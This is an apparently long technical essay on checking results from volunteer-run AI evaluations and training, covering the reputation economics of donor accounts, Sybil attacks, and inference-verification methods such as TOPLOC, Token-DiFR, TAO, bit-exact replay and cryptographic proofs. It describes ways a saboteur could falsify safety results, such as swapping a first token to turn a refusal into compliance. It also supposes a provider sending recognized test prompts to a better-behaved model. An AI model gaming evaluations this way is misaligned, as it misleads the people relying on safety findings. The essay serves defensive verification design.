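Suppose a new account earns full standing after 20 correct work units, each of which costs 15 cents in electricity. Standing is therefore worth at most $3 as collateral, even on an account that has completed 10,000 work units. If the coordinator audits 5 percent of results and detects 90 percent of the fakes it audits, the threat of losing standing deters a donor from faking a work unit only if the gain is 13.5 cents or less. Requiring 500 work units raises the collateral to $75 and the limit to about $3.38. Leaderboard credit is better collateral, because a donor has to repeat all the work to regain it.

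*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) explains why honest newcomers have to bear some of this burden. In its model, strangers meet in pairs and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. In a single meeting, each person always does better by cheating, but two people who cooperate do better than two who cheat. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

A group whose members can't change their names can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated last time. If members can freely take new names, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment, so the group has to treat all newcomers worse than members with good records. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group where a few people make mistakes or act maliciously. If a fraction *α* of the members is replaced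 each round, the group loses a share *α*/(2 − *α*) of the benefits of full cooperation to these dues. That share is about 5 percent when a tenth of the members are replaced each round.

Dues needn't be so wasteful in volunteer computing. Newcomers can do ordinary work that the coordinator also sends to established donors, and wait a few months before they receive any work that an important conclusion depends on. Their answers are still useful, though the project has to run extra copies of the work. But a waiting period does little against someone who plans ahead, because they can open 50 accounts today and use them all once the period ends.

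Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee, but a fee that poor members can afford may not deter rich ones. It would also be odd to charge people who are offering their computers for free.

They prefer to give each person one pseudonym that can't be replaced. A trusted organization checks who the person is and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Donors stay anonymous, but a banned donor can't get a second signed pseudonym. Real-name accounts are simpler, and a researcher caught faking results could lose the respect of colleagues as well as the account. But real names would discourage people who don't want an employer or an AI company to know they take part.

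### One person with many accounts

Accounts that are easy to create also undermine voting, because all the matching answers to a work unit may come from one person. That person may not intend any harm. Fernández Anta and colleagues describe groups in which one member does the calculation and all of them submit the result. A donor with two accounts could likewise submit one result twice to earn double credit. The answer will usually be right, but if the donor's graphics card made a mistake, both copies will contain it.

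In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur examines whether a system can detect false identities without a trusted authority to vouch for people. The system could ask every account to solve a computing puzzle within a time limit. But the puzzle must be easy enough for the slowest honest machine, so someone with a machine 20 times faster can pass as 20 people. The system also has to test all the accounts at once, because otherwise one machine can solve the puzzles one after another and pass as any number of people.

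If existing members vouched for new ones instead, and each newcomer needed three sponsors, anyone who controlled three accounts could admit as many more as they liked. Douceur concludes that a large system can't reliably tell people apart unless some authority certifies who they are.

A volunteer project already has a coordinator that could act as this authority. The organizers of a project with 50 invited donors can speak to each donor and limit how many others each may recommend. A project with 10,000 donors could do this for the few hundred whose answers it relies on most and treat the others' agreement as weaker evidence.

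### Donors who want a false result

All these deterrents work only if the cheater values something the project can take away. Christoforou and colleagues call workers "malicious" if they return wrong answers whatever the rewards, and under their scoring rules the project stops choosing such workers. But they assume that malicious workers always give wrong answers, which makes them easy to recognize, whereas a patient saboteur would first earn a good record by answering correctly.

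A well-documented case of sabotage occurred in a 2011 contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, which offered $50,000 for reassembling documents shredded into roughly 10,000 pieces. A team led by Manuel Cebrian at the University of California, San Diego, let anyone join online. The team reached the top five before attackers undid its work. It finished sixth, which UC San Diego attributed partly to the sabotage.

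During the contest, Federal News Network quoted Cebrian as saying that at least three or four people had attacked together overnight. OODA Loop's *How a lone hacker shredded the myth of crowdsourcing* (2016) later blamed one person, who spent no more than a couple of hours on the attacks. *Error and attack tolerance of collective problem solving*, a study of the contest, records one attack that lasted 72 minutes, only 19 of which were spent attacking. Cebrian's team responded by planning a separate, invitation-only puzzle board for its best performers.

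Participants in that contest could undo one another's work, but donors to a BOINC project can't. A single false answer therefore does less damage in volunteer computing, but it is also harder to notice. The researchers thought the attacks did most harm by driving away participants and disrupting recruitment. A safety project could lose donors in the same way if it had to withdraw a sabotaged result.

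The inequality shows why penalties can't stop a determined saboteur. If an account is worth $75 and audits detect 90 percent of false results, auditing every result deters only people who would gain $67.50 or less. A developer about to release a model might value a favourable safety result at millions of dollars, and a competitor might pay for an unfavourable one. A campaigner who is sure a model is dangerous might invent evidence without being paid. No such case seems to have been reported in volunteer AI research, but its results have rarely been important enough for anyone to want to fake them.

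The coordinator should therefore check more when someone could gain more from a false result, however good the donor's record is. Spot checks and the donor's standing are probably enough for an exploratory comparison of two prompts. If a company or regulator might use the finding to decide whether to release a model, the researchers should rerun the whole test on machines they control. Donors can still help by searching widely for harmful behaviour, but if they report none, a project that can't repeat the search shouldn't call the model safe.

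## How can a language-model evaluation be checked?

Audits deter cheating only if the coordinator can tell a false answer from an honest one. Honest runs of the same language model often give different answers to the same prompt, so the coordinator can't reliably detect cheating by running the prompt again and comparing the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which running one prompt 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B with random sampling turned off produced 80 different outputs.

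### Why honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

Graphics cards split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the card, the software version and the number of prompts in the batch. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines, which identified changing batch sizes on busy servers as the main reason AI services give different answers to the same prompt. A donor who runs eight prompts together may therefore get a different answer to one of them than a donor who runs that prompt alone on the same type of card.

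Suppose two donors ask a model whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products, and the model always picks the token with the highest score.

| | Donor A | Donor B |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Never" | 8.4002 | 8.4000 |
| Score for "It" | 8.4001 | 8.4001 |
| First token | Never | It |
| Second token | mix | depends |

Rounding changed one score by 0.0002, which was enough to change the first token. The model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so, as *Sable* (2026) notes, one changed choice changes every later token. The two answers could therefore get different grades, even though both donors did the work honestly. Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem, because the same model, input and seed can give different outputs on different graphics cards (*Hawkeye*, 2026).

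A coordinator could compare meanings instead of words. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes work by Zhou that does this for AI agents by replaying a run and checking whether the agent used its tools similarly. But a model that takes less compute may give answers with much the same meaning, and the two honest answers about cleaning products would fail the test.

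Another option is to compare statistics over many answers. Karvonen and colleagues describe one such test, which needs about 100 reference answers per prompt and can't reliably distinguish an 8-bit version of a model from the uncompressed original.

### Replaying an answer in one pass

Checking the donor's finished answer works better than generating the answer again. The checker, a machine the coordinator trusts, feeds the prompt and the donor's answer into its own copy of the model. At each position, the model calculates what should come next given the donor's earlier tokens, so a token that changed because of rounding causes a mismatch only at its own position.

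This is also faster than generating text, because one pass through the model's parameters covers the whole answer. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model that Prime Intellect trained partly on untrusted computers, reports a speedup of up to 100 times. At three to five times the speed, the eight hours of checking in the earlier spot-check plan would take 1.6 to 2.7 hours.

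### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

The checker also needs something to compare, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the donor send fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Prime Intellect used these fingerprints to check the untrusted computers in INTELLECT-2.

Just before a model scores the possible next tokens, it computes a list of numbers called the last hidden state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 numbers. Once every 32 tokens, the donor's software records the positions and values of the 128 largest, because rounding affects them least. It then packs these into the coefficients of a polynomial, which serves as a 258-byte fingerprint. A 2,000-token answer needs about 16 kilobytes of fingerprints, twice the size of its text.

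The checker replays the answer and compares its own numbers with the donor's. A computer stores a number in a form much like scientific notation, with an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents match.

| Difference between donor and checker | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
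|---|---|
| Graphics cards only (A100 and RTX 4090) | At most 20 |
| Software for the model's attention step only | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid the topic of poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no missed changes and no false flags. The absence of false flags is weak evidence by itself, because they set the limit of 38 after studying errors from the same honest runs. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is stronger evidence.

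Compression is harder to detect. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, and thought the donor and checker might need the same hardware and software. Karvonen and colleagues found that one fixed limit fails for such changes, but when they calibrated the limit for each model, these fingerprints from a few tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy.

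A more serious weakness is that a volunteer can produce valid fingerprints by running the right model over text from any source. A cheat can generate the answers with a small model, run the large model over them once, and send the resulting fingerprints. A saboteur can replace a harmful answer with a handwritten refusal and pass the check in the same way. Fingerprints alone are therefore a poor defence for a safety evaluation.

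### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking how the donor's model chose each token. Programs such as vLLM add a random number, called noise, to each candidate's score and pick the highest total. The seed determines the noise. If the coordinator sends a seed with each prompt, the checker can recreate the noise and find the token that the model should have picked. It then measures

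gap = (score + T × noise) for the checker's token − (score + T × noise) for the donor's token,

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are. Suppose *T* is 1 and the checker calculates these totals:

| Candidate | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 10.00 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| "risky" | 9.00 | 1.49 | 10.49 |
| "fine" | 7.00 | −0.30 | 6.70 |

The checker would pick "safe". If a donor returned "risky" instead, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain, but the gap for "fine" is 3.80, which is much more suspicious. The checker caps extreme gaps, averages all the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

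Donors send only the text the model generates and can use standard software. The coordinator has to choose the random seeds, because otherwise a donor could try different seeds until the model gave the answer they wanted. In honest runs, more than 98 percent of tokens match the checker's exactly.

The next table shows how well the method, called Token-DiFR, separated false batches from honest ones on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The method was allowed to flag at most 1 percent of the honest batches. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

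| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

By these figures, one 2,000-token answer could expose a 4-bit copy of the model. A project should check a few more answers, because the test batches mixed tokens from many answers, and tokens from a single answer vary less. When the donor and checker had the same type of card and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the change in temperature.

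An answer that a person or another model wrote should look at least as suspicious as one from the wrong seed, so the check should catch most invented transcripts. A careful saboteur could instead change only the first word of a refusal, from "Sorry" to "Sure", and let the correct model continue with the correct seed. Only one token would then have a large gap, and the average over 2,000 tokens would hide it.

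The checker can also look for single large gaps, but honest runs contain some too. With Llama 3.1 8B, at least 1 in 10,000 honest tokens had a gap above about 1.8, so at least one in six honest 2,000-token answers would contain a gap that large. A saboteur could change a word undetected when the model had nearly chosen the replacement anyway. Stricter limits on the first few tokens would help, since an early change can turn a refusal into compliance.

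Karvonen and colleagues also tried the method on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the noise and the need for a shared seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three companies' answers differed more. Two of the three used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A donor whose work is flagged may likewise have made an honest mistake in the settings, but the coordinator still has to rerun the work.

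Software can affect a model's answers as much as hardware does. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the answers differed about as much as with 8-bit working memory. A project should therefore give every donor the same program in a container.

They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, though they sketch how to extend it. Based on the speeds in the earlier table, producing answers without speculative decoding could take nearly three times as long.

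The paper also proposes its own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, which reduces the hidden state to a few random mixtures of its numbers. It can detect a 4-bit model within about two to four tokens and needs 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It has the same weakness with invented text, so the paper recommends using it with the seed check when confidence matters most.

### Settling a dispute

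If a donor rejects the coordinator's verdict, a referee may have to decide who is right. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) narrows such a dispute to one small step that the referee can check with little computation.

One method divides a model into basic operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The models tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 of these operations. To set the tolerances, the models were first run on several types of graphics card, including the RTX 4090. The tolerance for each operation is three times the largest difference between its results on those cards.

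The donor returns an answer with a hash that ties it to the model and the input. A challenger who reruns the calculation and gets a result outside the tolerance can open a dispute. The donor then divides the calculation into two parts and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The challenger picks the first part whose output is wrong, and the donor divides that part again. A single operation remains after 11 to 13 rounds, or after about three if the donor divides into 12 parts each time.

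The referee first checks whether the result of the disputed operation is off by more than rounding could cause. This limit is loose, so if the result passes, a small committee recomputes the operation and votes on whether the result falls within the tighter measured tolerance.

Normal runs take about 0.3 percent longer with this system. In a dispute, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the computing of one ordinary pass through the model. None of 1,000 honest inputs per model led to a false dispute. Yao and colleagues tried to change models' outputs by altering numbers within the measured tolerances, and none of 1,250 attempts per model succeeded. When they used only the looser limits, up to 2.4 percent of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

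A language model's answer takes many passes through the model, so the two sides would first have to find the earliest token they disagree about. Yao and colleagues suggest a fixed rule for choosing between tokens with nearly equal scores, so that honest machines pick the same one. But small differences in the scores could still mean that the rule applies on one machine and not on another.

A volunteer project will rarely need this system, because its coordinator can replay the whole answer and donors already trust the project with their computers. The system makes more sense for a market where the buyer and seller have no referee they both trust. The tests also stored numbers in 32 bits, and at that precision an 8-billion-parameter model would fill an RTX 5090's memory. The system may also need to be recalibrated for new cards or software.

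### Reproducing every bit

All these tolerances leave a saboteur some room. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a checker can often do without them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that runs of most models matched to the last bit if they had the same

- type of graphics card
- model file, including its compression
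- division of the model among cards
- software versions
- batch size at every step.

Two A100 cards from different cloud companies gave identical results. The results depended on how many other prompts there were, not on their content. If a donor records these five things, a checker using the same type of card and the same random seed can repeat the run and expect an exact match.

Some routines for running compressed models can give varying results because they add partial results in whatever order they arrive. One 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B gave identical results with a routine called Marlin but varying results with another called ExLlama. A project that sends compressed models to donors should therefore specify the routine as well as the model file.

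A coordinator won't own every type of card that its donors use. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia data-centre cards. For one attention block of the small model Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million numbers he compared. The program could let a coordinator check work done on cards it doesn't own. However, he reports no such results for home graphics cards, and imitating a card takes much more computing than using one.

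*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) instead uses routines that always add numbers in the same order. They multiply matrices at 95 to 98 percent of the normal speed. Every result matched in 10,000 runs on two machines with H100 cards, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. Each comparison covered the model's internal scores as well as its text, and the scores from the A100 and H100 differed by only about one ten-millionth, so the text may often have been the same.

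Alves and colleagues traced some early mismatches to faulty memory and dealt with it by turning on error correction. A volunteer project should expect more such mismatches, because many donors' graphics cards showed memory errors in the Folding@home test.

Exact matching would expose a saboteur who changes even one word. It also lets a coordinator send the same work unit to two donors with the same type of card and compare short hashes of the results, as BOINC does when it groups similar machines. If the hashes differ, the coordinator can replay both answers to find out why.

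### Which method suits home computers?

| Method | What the donor sends | Cards in the tests | Does it work across different cards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Text and fingerprints | A100, RTX 4090 | Yes for another model or prompt, less reliably for light compression |
| Token-DiFR | Text only | A100, H200 | Yes, but small changes are harder to detect |
| TAO | Text and a hash, with more data in a dispute | RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100, H100 | Yes, after calibration |
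| Exact replay | Text, a hash and the five conditions | A100, L40, L40S, H100 | Only if the checker can imitate the donor's card |
| EigenAI | Text and a signed record | A100, H100 | No |

Token-DiFR looks like the best starting point for a volunteer project, because it tolerates different cards, checks the choice of words and requires little from donors. Its tests used 16-bit models as the honest version, but many donors will run 4-bit ones. Before a study starts, the coordinator should run a few hundred prompts with the 4-bit file on each common type of card to see how much honest answers differ.

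For all of these methods, the checker needs a graphics card or must emulate one on an ordinary processor. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic commitments to avoid rerunning the model, and reports that this adds less than 1 percent to the time needed to produce an answer.

### How far faked answers move a score

A coordinator shouldn't accept a score on its own. If donors return full transcripts, the coordinator can grade them all in the same way and notice missing answers. But this can't correct for answers that a donor made up. They change the total by

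shift = share of answers faked × (their average score − the score they should have had).

If 5 percent of the answers are fake and score 20 points too high, the overall score rises by 1 point. A donor who skips the work could easily cause this. For example, if a model refuses 80 percent of prompts and a donor who handles 5 percent of them reports a refusal every time, the project will publish a refusal rate of 81 percent.

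A 1-point error from faked answers hardly matters in a small study. With 500 independent answers, chance alone can move an 80 percent refusal rate by about 3.5 points either way. With 50,000, chance moves it by only 0.35 points, or about 0.8 if the model always responds to the same prompt in the same way, making the five samples per prompt redundant. The same 1-point error would then look like a real finding. More answers reduce the effect of chance but not of faking, so large evaluations need more reliable checks.

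Faked answers can also hide a real effect. Suppose a new system prompt raises the refusal rate from 80 to 81 percent. If 5 percent of the answers under the old prompt are invented refusals, both prompts appear to have a rate of 81 percent, and the difference disappears. If 5 percent are invented refusals under both prompts, the new prompt's rate appears to be 81.95 percent, and the difference shrinks only from 1 point to 0.95. Dividing the work for each prompt randomly among many donors makes it more likely that both prompts have a similar share of fakes.

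A saboteur can do as much damage with fewer false answers. A saboteur who runs 2,500 of the 50,000 prompts can leave the 2,000 genuine refusals alone and change the other 500 answers to refusals. This also raises the overall refusal rate by 1 percentage point, with only 1 percent of all the answers falsified.

Spot checks limit how large such an error can be. If *n* randomly chosen answers all pass, the coordinator can be 95 percent sure that at most about 3/*n* of the answers are false. For the 1,450 checks in the earlier plan, that limit is 0.2 percent. Even if every false answer reversed the true result, the refusal rate would be off by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the checks detect only 90 percent of false answers, the limit rises to 0.23 percent.

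This is good enough for an average but not for a rare event, since 0.2 percent of 50,000 answers is still 100 false ones.

Published results should give both the score and the number of answers the coordinator replayed. If a leaderboard marks a score as "verified", readers need to know whether someone replayed the answers or only regraded the transcripts.

### Closed models on a donor's subscription

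Checking is much harder when a donor uses a subscription to a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) explains that fingerprints and seed replay work only if the checker has the model's parameters, the full input text and the random seed. Users of a closed model never have all three. The provider may also change the model between the donor's run and the check.

The coordinator can still compare donors' results. Suppose 50 donors each run 1,000 randomly assigned prompts on a model that refuses 80 percent of them. An honest donor's refusal rate will usually fall within 2.5 percentage points of 80 percent. The comparison will reveal a donor who used an older model that refuses only 50 percent, but not one who changed 10 answers. Two or three honest donors will probably fall outside the range by chance, so the coordinator should investigate before accusing anyone.

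The researcher can also rerun some of the prompts. At the January 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.5, generating 1,450 answers of 2,000 tokens through the API would cost about $73. Rerunning the prompts in the donors' own app would be a fairer comparison, because the app adds its own instructions. Either way, the researcher can compare only overall patterns, because a new answer may differ from the donor's even if the donor reported it honestly.

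A provider could make an evaluation much easier to check by signing a record of each exchange that includes the model's name and version, the time, and hashes of the full input and the output. Alves and colleagues already attach a similar record to each answer from EigenAI. A donor couldn't then invent or edit an answer without the coordinator noticing. The donor could still ask the same question ten times and submit the answer they liked best. The provider could make this harder by numbering every request from an account, which would reveal any that the donor left out.

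*FlashProve-Next* objects that a signed record is only a statement by the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. This objection is strong if the user suspects the provider of secretly substituting a cheaper model. It matters less in a volunteer project where the main aim is to catch dishonest donors. It still matters for safety evaluations, however, because they also test the provider's own product. A provider that recognized the test prompts could send them to a better-behaved version of the model and sign the results.

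## Can a result carry proof that the work was done?

Replaying an answer takes less computing than generating it, but the coordinator still needs a graphics card and a copy of the model. Donors could save the coordinator that work by returning a proof with each result, provided the proof was quick to check and hard to forge. Volunteers who search for prime numbers have done this since 2020.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS, tests whether numbers of the form 2ᴾ − 1 are prime. For almost 25 years, it ran every test on one computer and later repeated it on another. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, the repeat took as long as the first test and usually came about eight years later. About 1.5 percent of tests that seemed to run normally gave wrong results, as did about half of those that reported an error. GIMPS also shifted the starting value by a random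 amount, so a bug was very unlikely to produce the same wrong answer twice.

In 2018, GIMPS adopted a test with a built-in check that catches nearly all hardware errors. GIMPS still had to repeat each test, because the check didn't rule out bugs in the program or forged results.

### A proof for repeated squaring

To test 2ᴾ − 1, the donor's computer starts with 3 and squares it *P* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 2ᴾ − 1. If the number is prime, the last remainder is 9. For 2¹¹ − 1, which is 2047, the remainders include these:

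| Squarings done | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 358 | 1545 | 929 |

The last remainder isn't 9, so 2047 isn't prime. A checker could repeat all 11 squarings, but Pietrzak describes a quicker way in *Simple Verifiable Delay Functions*.

Take the first eight squarings, which lead from 3 to 1545. The donor also reports the halfway number, 358. This splits the result into two claims, that four squarings turn 3 into 358 and that four more turn 358 into 1545. The checker picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as a power to merge the two claims into one:

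new start = 3³ × 358, which leaves a remainder of 1478

new end = 358³ × 1545, which leaves a remainder of 968.

The checker then squares 1478 four times and gets 968, so the claim passes. If the donor had reported 1546 instead of 1545, the new end would have been 175 and the check would have failed.

Merging works because squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares of its parts. With numbers as large as those GIMPS tests, a false claim has almost no chance of going undetected after the merge. But the donor must report the halfway number before learning the random one, or they could work backwards to a false result that passes. In practice, the software calculates the random number from a hash of what the donor has already reported, so the two sides don't need to exchange messages.

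The merged claim has the same form as the original, so the checker can halve it again. The largest known prime in October 2024 had an exponent *P* of 136,279,841, and testing it took that many squarings. Eight halvings leave 1/256 of the squarings, or about 532,000. This fits GIMPS's statement that checking a proof takes less than 0.5 percent of the work of repeating the test.

GIMPS expected the proofs to nearly double its output in the long run. By April 2021, the proofs had saved tens of thousands of repeat tests, and GIMPS stopped assigning first tests of the old kind. It still has old results to repeat, and it took until September 2025 to finish double-checking every candidate smaller than a prime it had found seven and a half years earlier.

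GIMPS's proofs depend on the structure of the calculation. *An Efficient Modular Exponentiation Proof Scheme* (2022) explains that they became possible for exponents that are powers of 2, where the calculation consists entirely of squaring, so every step is the same exact operation on whole numbers. The method can't be applied to an evaluation of a language model, because the model rounds its numbers and, for many of its operations, merging two inputs doesn't merge the outputs.

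### Training has no single right answer

Training a network is harder to check than testing whether a number is prime. Clemens found with MLC@Home that equally good networks can have very different parameters, so the project tested each one on new examples instead of comparing copies.

That test shows whether a network works, but not how the donor made it. A donor could return a hundred slightly altered copies of one good network. Each copy would pass, but together they would mislead a researcher studying how networks differ.

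A coordinator can make training repeatable by fixing the starting values, the order of the examples and the random seed. Honest runs then differ only because of rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed that difference too in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their method calculates with extra digits, rounds after each operation and records which way it rounded in doubtful cases, so the checker can round the same way. They got identical networks from three types of Nvidia card, including the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card.

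These records can be large. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 megabytes per training step for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, so a run of 100,000 steps would produce 1.8 terabytes. The checker would also have to repeat the whole training run, which takes at least as much computing as the donor used.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that takes less computation. The donor regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the network's parameters, during training. The checker starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and sees whether the result is close enough to the donor's. Honest training usually changes the parameters a little at a time, so the checker re-runs the stretches with the largest changes.

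Other researchers later found ways to forge these proofs, including attacks that Fang and colleagues published in 2023 in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. Arun and colleagues think the method may suit only low-value work. Its weaknesses come from the shortcuts that reduce the computation it needs. The checker has to tolerate rounding, so a forged step can pass if it is small enough. The checker also re-runs only a few stretches, and the donor can work out which ones.

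A donor who wants credit for training a network they copied could invent 1,000 checkpoints that lead to it in steps too small to fail the check. If the checker re-runs only the ten stretches with the largest changes, the donor can do real training for those ten and invent the rest. Choosing stretches at random would make it much riskier to mix real and invented training this way, but it wouldn't stop a donor who invents only small steps.

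### Two donors and a referee

A stronger method is to give the same training job to two donors and investigate only if their results differ. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. Verde, which Arun and colleagues built at the company Gensyn, applies it to neural networks. The referee who investigates could be the coordinator, and doesn't need enough computing power to run the job.

Suppose the job has 10,000 training steps and two donors each save a checkpoint every 100 steps. They send hashes of the checkpoints to the referee, and the hashes match up to step 6,200 but differ at step 6,300. Both donors repeat those 100 steps, or 1 percent of the job, and send a hash after each one. The hashes first differ at step 6,242.

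As in TAO, the dispute then narrows to a single operation. The donors list the operations in that step, with hashes of their inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first difference between the lists. If the donors disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee can resolve this using the model's design and the earlier hashes. If they disagree only about the output, the referee recomputes that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

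The storage that checkpoints need depends on the size of the network. A hundred checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes, while the same number for one of MLC@Home's larger networks would need only about 55 megabytes.

Verde finds the right result if at least one donor is honest, whereas voting needs an honest majority. If 5 percent of results are false and donors act independently, two donors return matching false results at most 0.25 percent of the time, while two-out-of-three voting could accept a false result 0.7 percent of the time. As with voting, one person who controls both donor accounts can defeat Verde, so the coordinator still needs to check some matching results.

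Honest donors also have to get identical results, or rounding differences will cause disputes. Like EigenAI, Verde uses routines that fix the order of additions. On an A100 data-centre card, training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer with these routines. On the T4, an Nvidia card with 16 gigabytes of memory, training took almost five times as long. Across both donors, the job would use 3.3 times the usual computing on A100s and 9.5 times on T4s. The routines also work only with 32-bit numbers and one card per machine.

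With volunteers, one donor may have gone offline or deleted the checkpoints by the time the other finishes, and the coordinator would then have to send the job to someone else. For a network that trains in an hour, running a third copy from the start is easier. Refereeing makes more sense for jobs that last days, such as fine-tuning a language model to see whether its behaviour changes.

### Successes are easier to check than failures

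Sometimes the coordinator can test a result directly, without knowing how the donor got it. If an agent in a project like autoresearch@home reports a change that improves a model, the coordinator can re-run the experiment. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, so repeating every success would add about 3 percent to the work. The repeat should use a new random seed and fresh test data where possible, in case the first result was luck.

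Repeating the other 680 experiments would nearly double the work, so researchers rarely do it. A false report of failure can then stay on record and discourage others from retrying a good idea. GIMPS had the same imbalance before it introduced proofs. In 2024 it confirmed a newly reported prime in about a week, using several programs and types of hardware, but it used to take years to retest a number reported as *not* prime.

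The same applies to safety tests. A coordinator can quickly retry the few prompts that reportedly got past a model's refusals, but not the thousands that reportedly failed.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof would make a report of failure as hard to fake as a report of success. The donor's computer would run the model and produce a file showing that a particular set of parameters gave a particular answer. Anyone could check the file without running the model. Some of these proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing about the parameters.

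A small example shows how checking can take less work than computing. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a table of parameters by a list of numbers. Suppose the table has rows (2, 1) and (3, 4), the list is (5, 6), and the donor returns (16, 39). The checker has already chosen two secret multipliers, 7 and 2, and used them to combine the rows:

7 × (2, 1) + 2 × (3, 4) = (20, 15).

It now compares 7 × 16 + 2 × 39 with 20 × 5 + 15 × 6. Both come to 190, so the answer passes. If the donor had returned (16, 40), the first sum would have been 192. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 8,000 multiplications instead of nearly 17 million.

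*Maverick* (2026) describes a system in which the checker stores combinations of the model's parameters and takes part while another computer generates the answer. That computer does no extra work, and the checker needs only 3.3 gigabytes of data for a model that takes up 400 gigabytes. But a volunteer project's coordinator would have to stay connected to every donor's computer while it generates answers.

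A donor can produce a proof for someone else to check later, but this takes far more computing. In early 2025, Ong and colleagues estimated that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days, or more than 16 minutes per token. Much of the improvement since then seems to come from proving many tokens together. The table gives times reported in *Sable*, including times for two other systems.

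| System | Model | Tokens | Card | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4, 400 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen3, 30 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 84.7 seconds |

Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve used 72 to 94 times as much graphics-card time as running the model normally. It also needs an 80-gigabyte card and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so it won't run on a home computer. A proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

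FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't cover random sampling, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Its proofs also apply to a version of the model that computes in whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 answers from ordinary software matched that version's top choice at every token. A donor therefore can't run the usual program and add a proof afterwards.

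*FlashProve-Next* attempts to prove ordinary inference with rounding and random sampling, but one proof for a model of just 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of graphics-card time.

### Proving an evaluation or running it again

Sable suits evaluations better than FlashProve because its proofs cover whole answers of up to 16,384 tokens, including random sampling from a seed the donor didn't choose. Sable doesn't hide the model's parameters, but this isn't a drawback for an open-weight model. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same text with Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as generating it with faster standard software.

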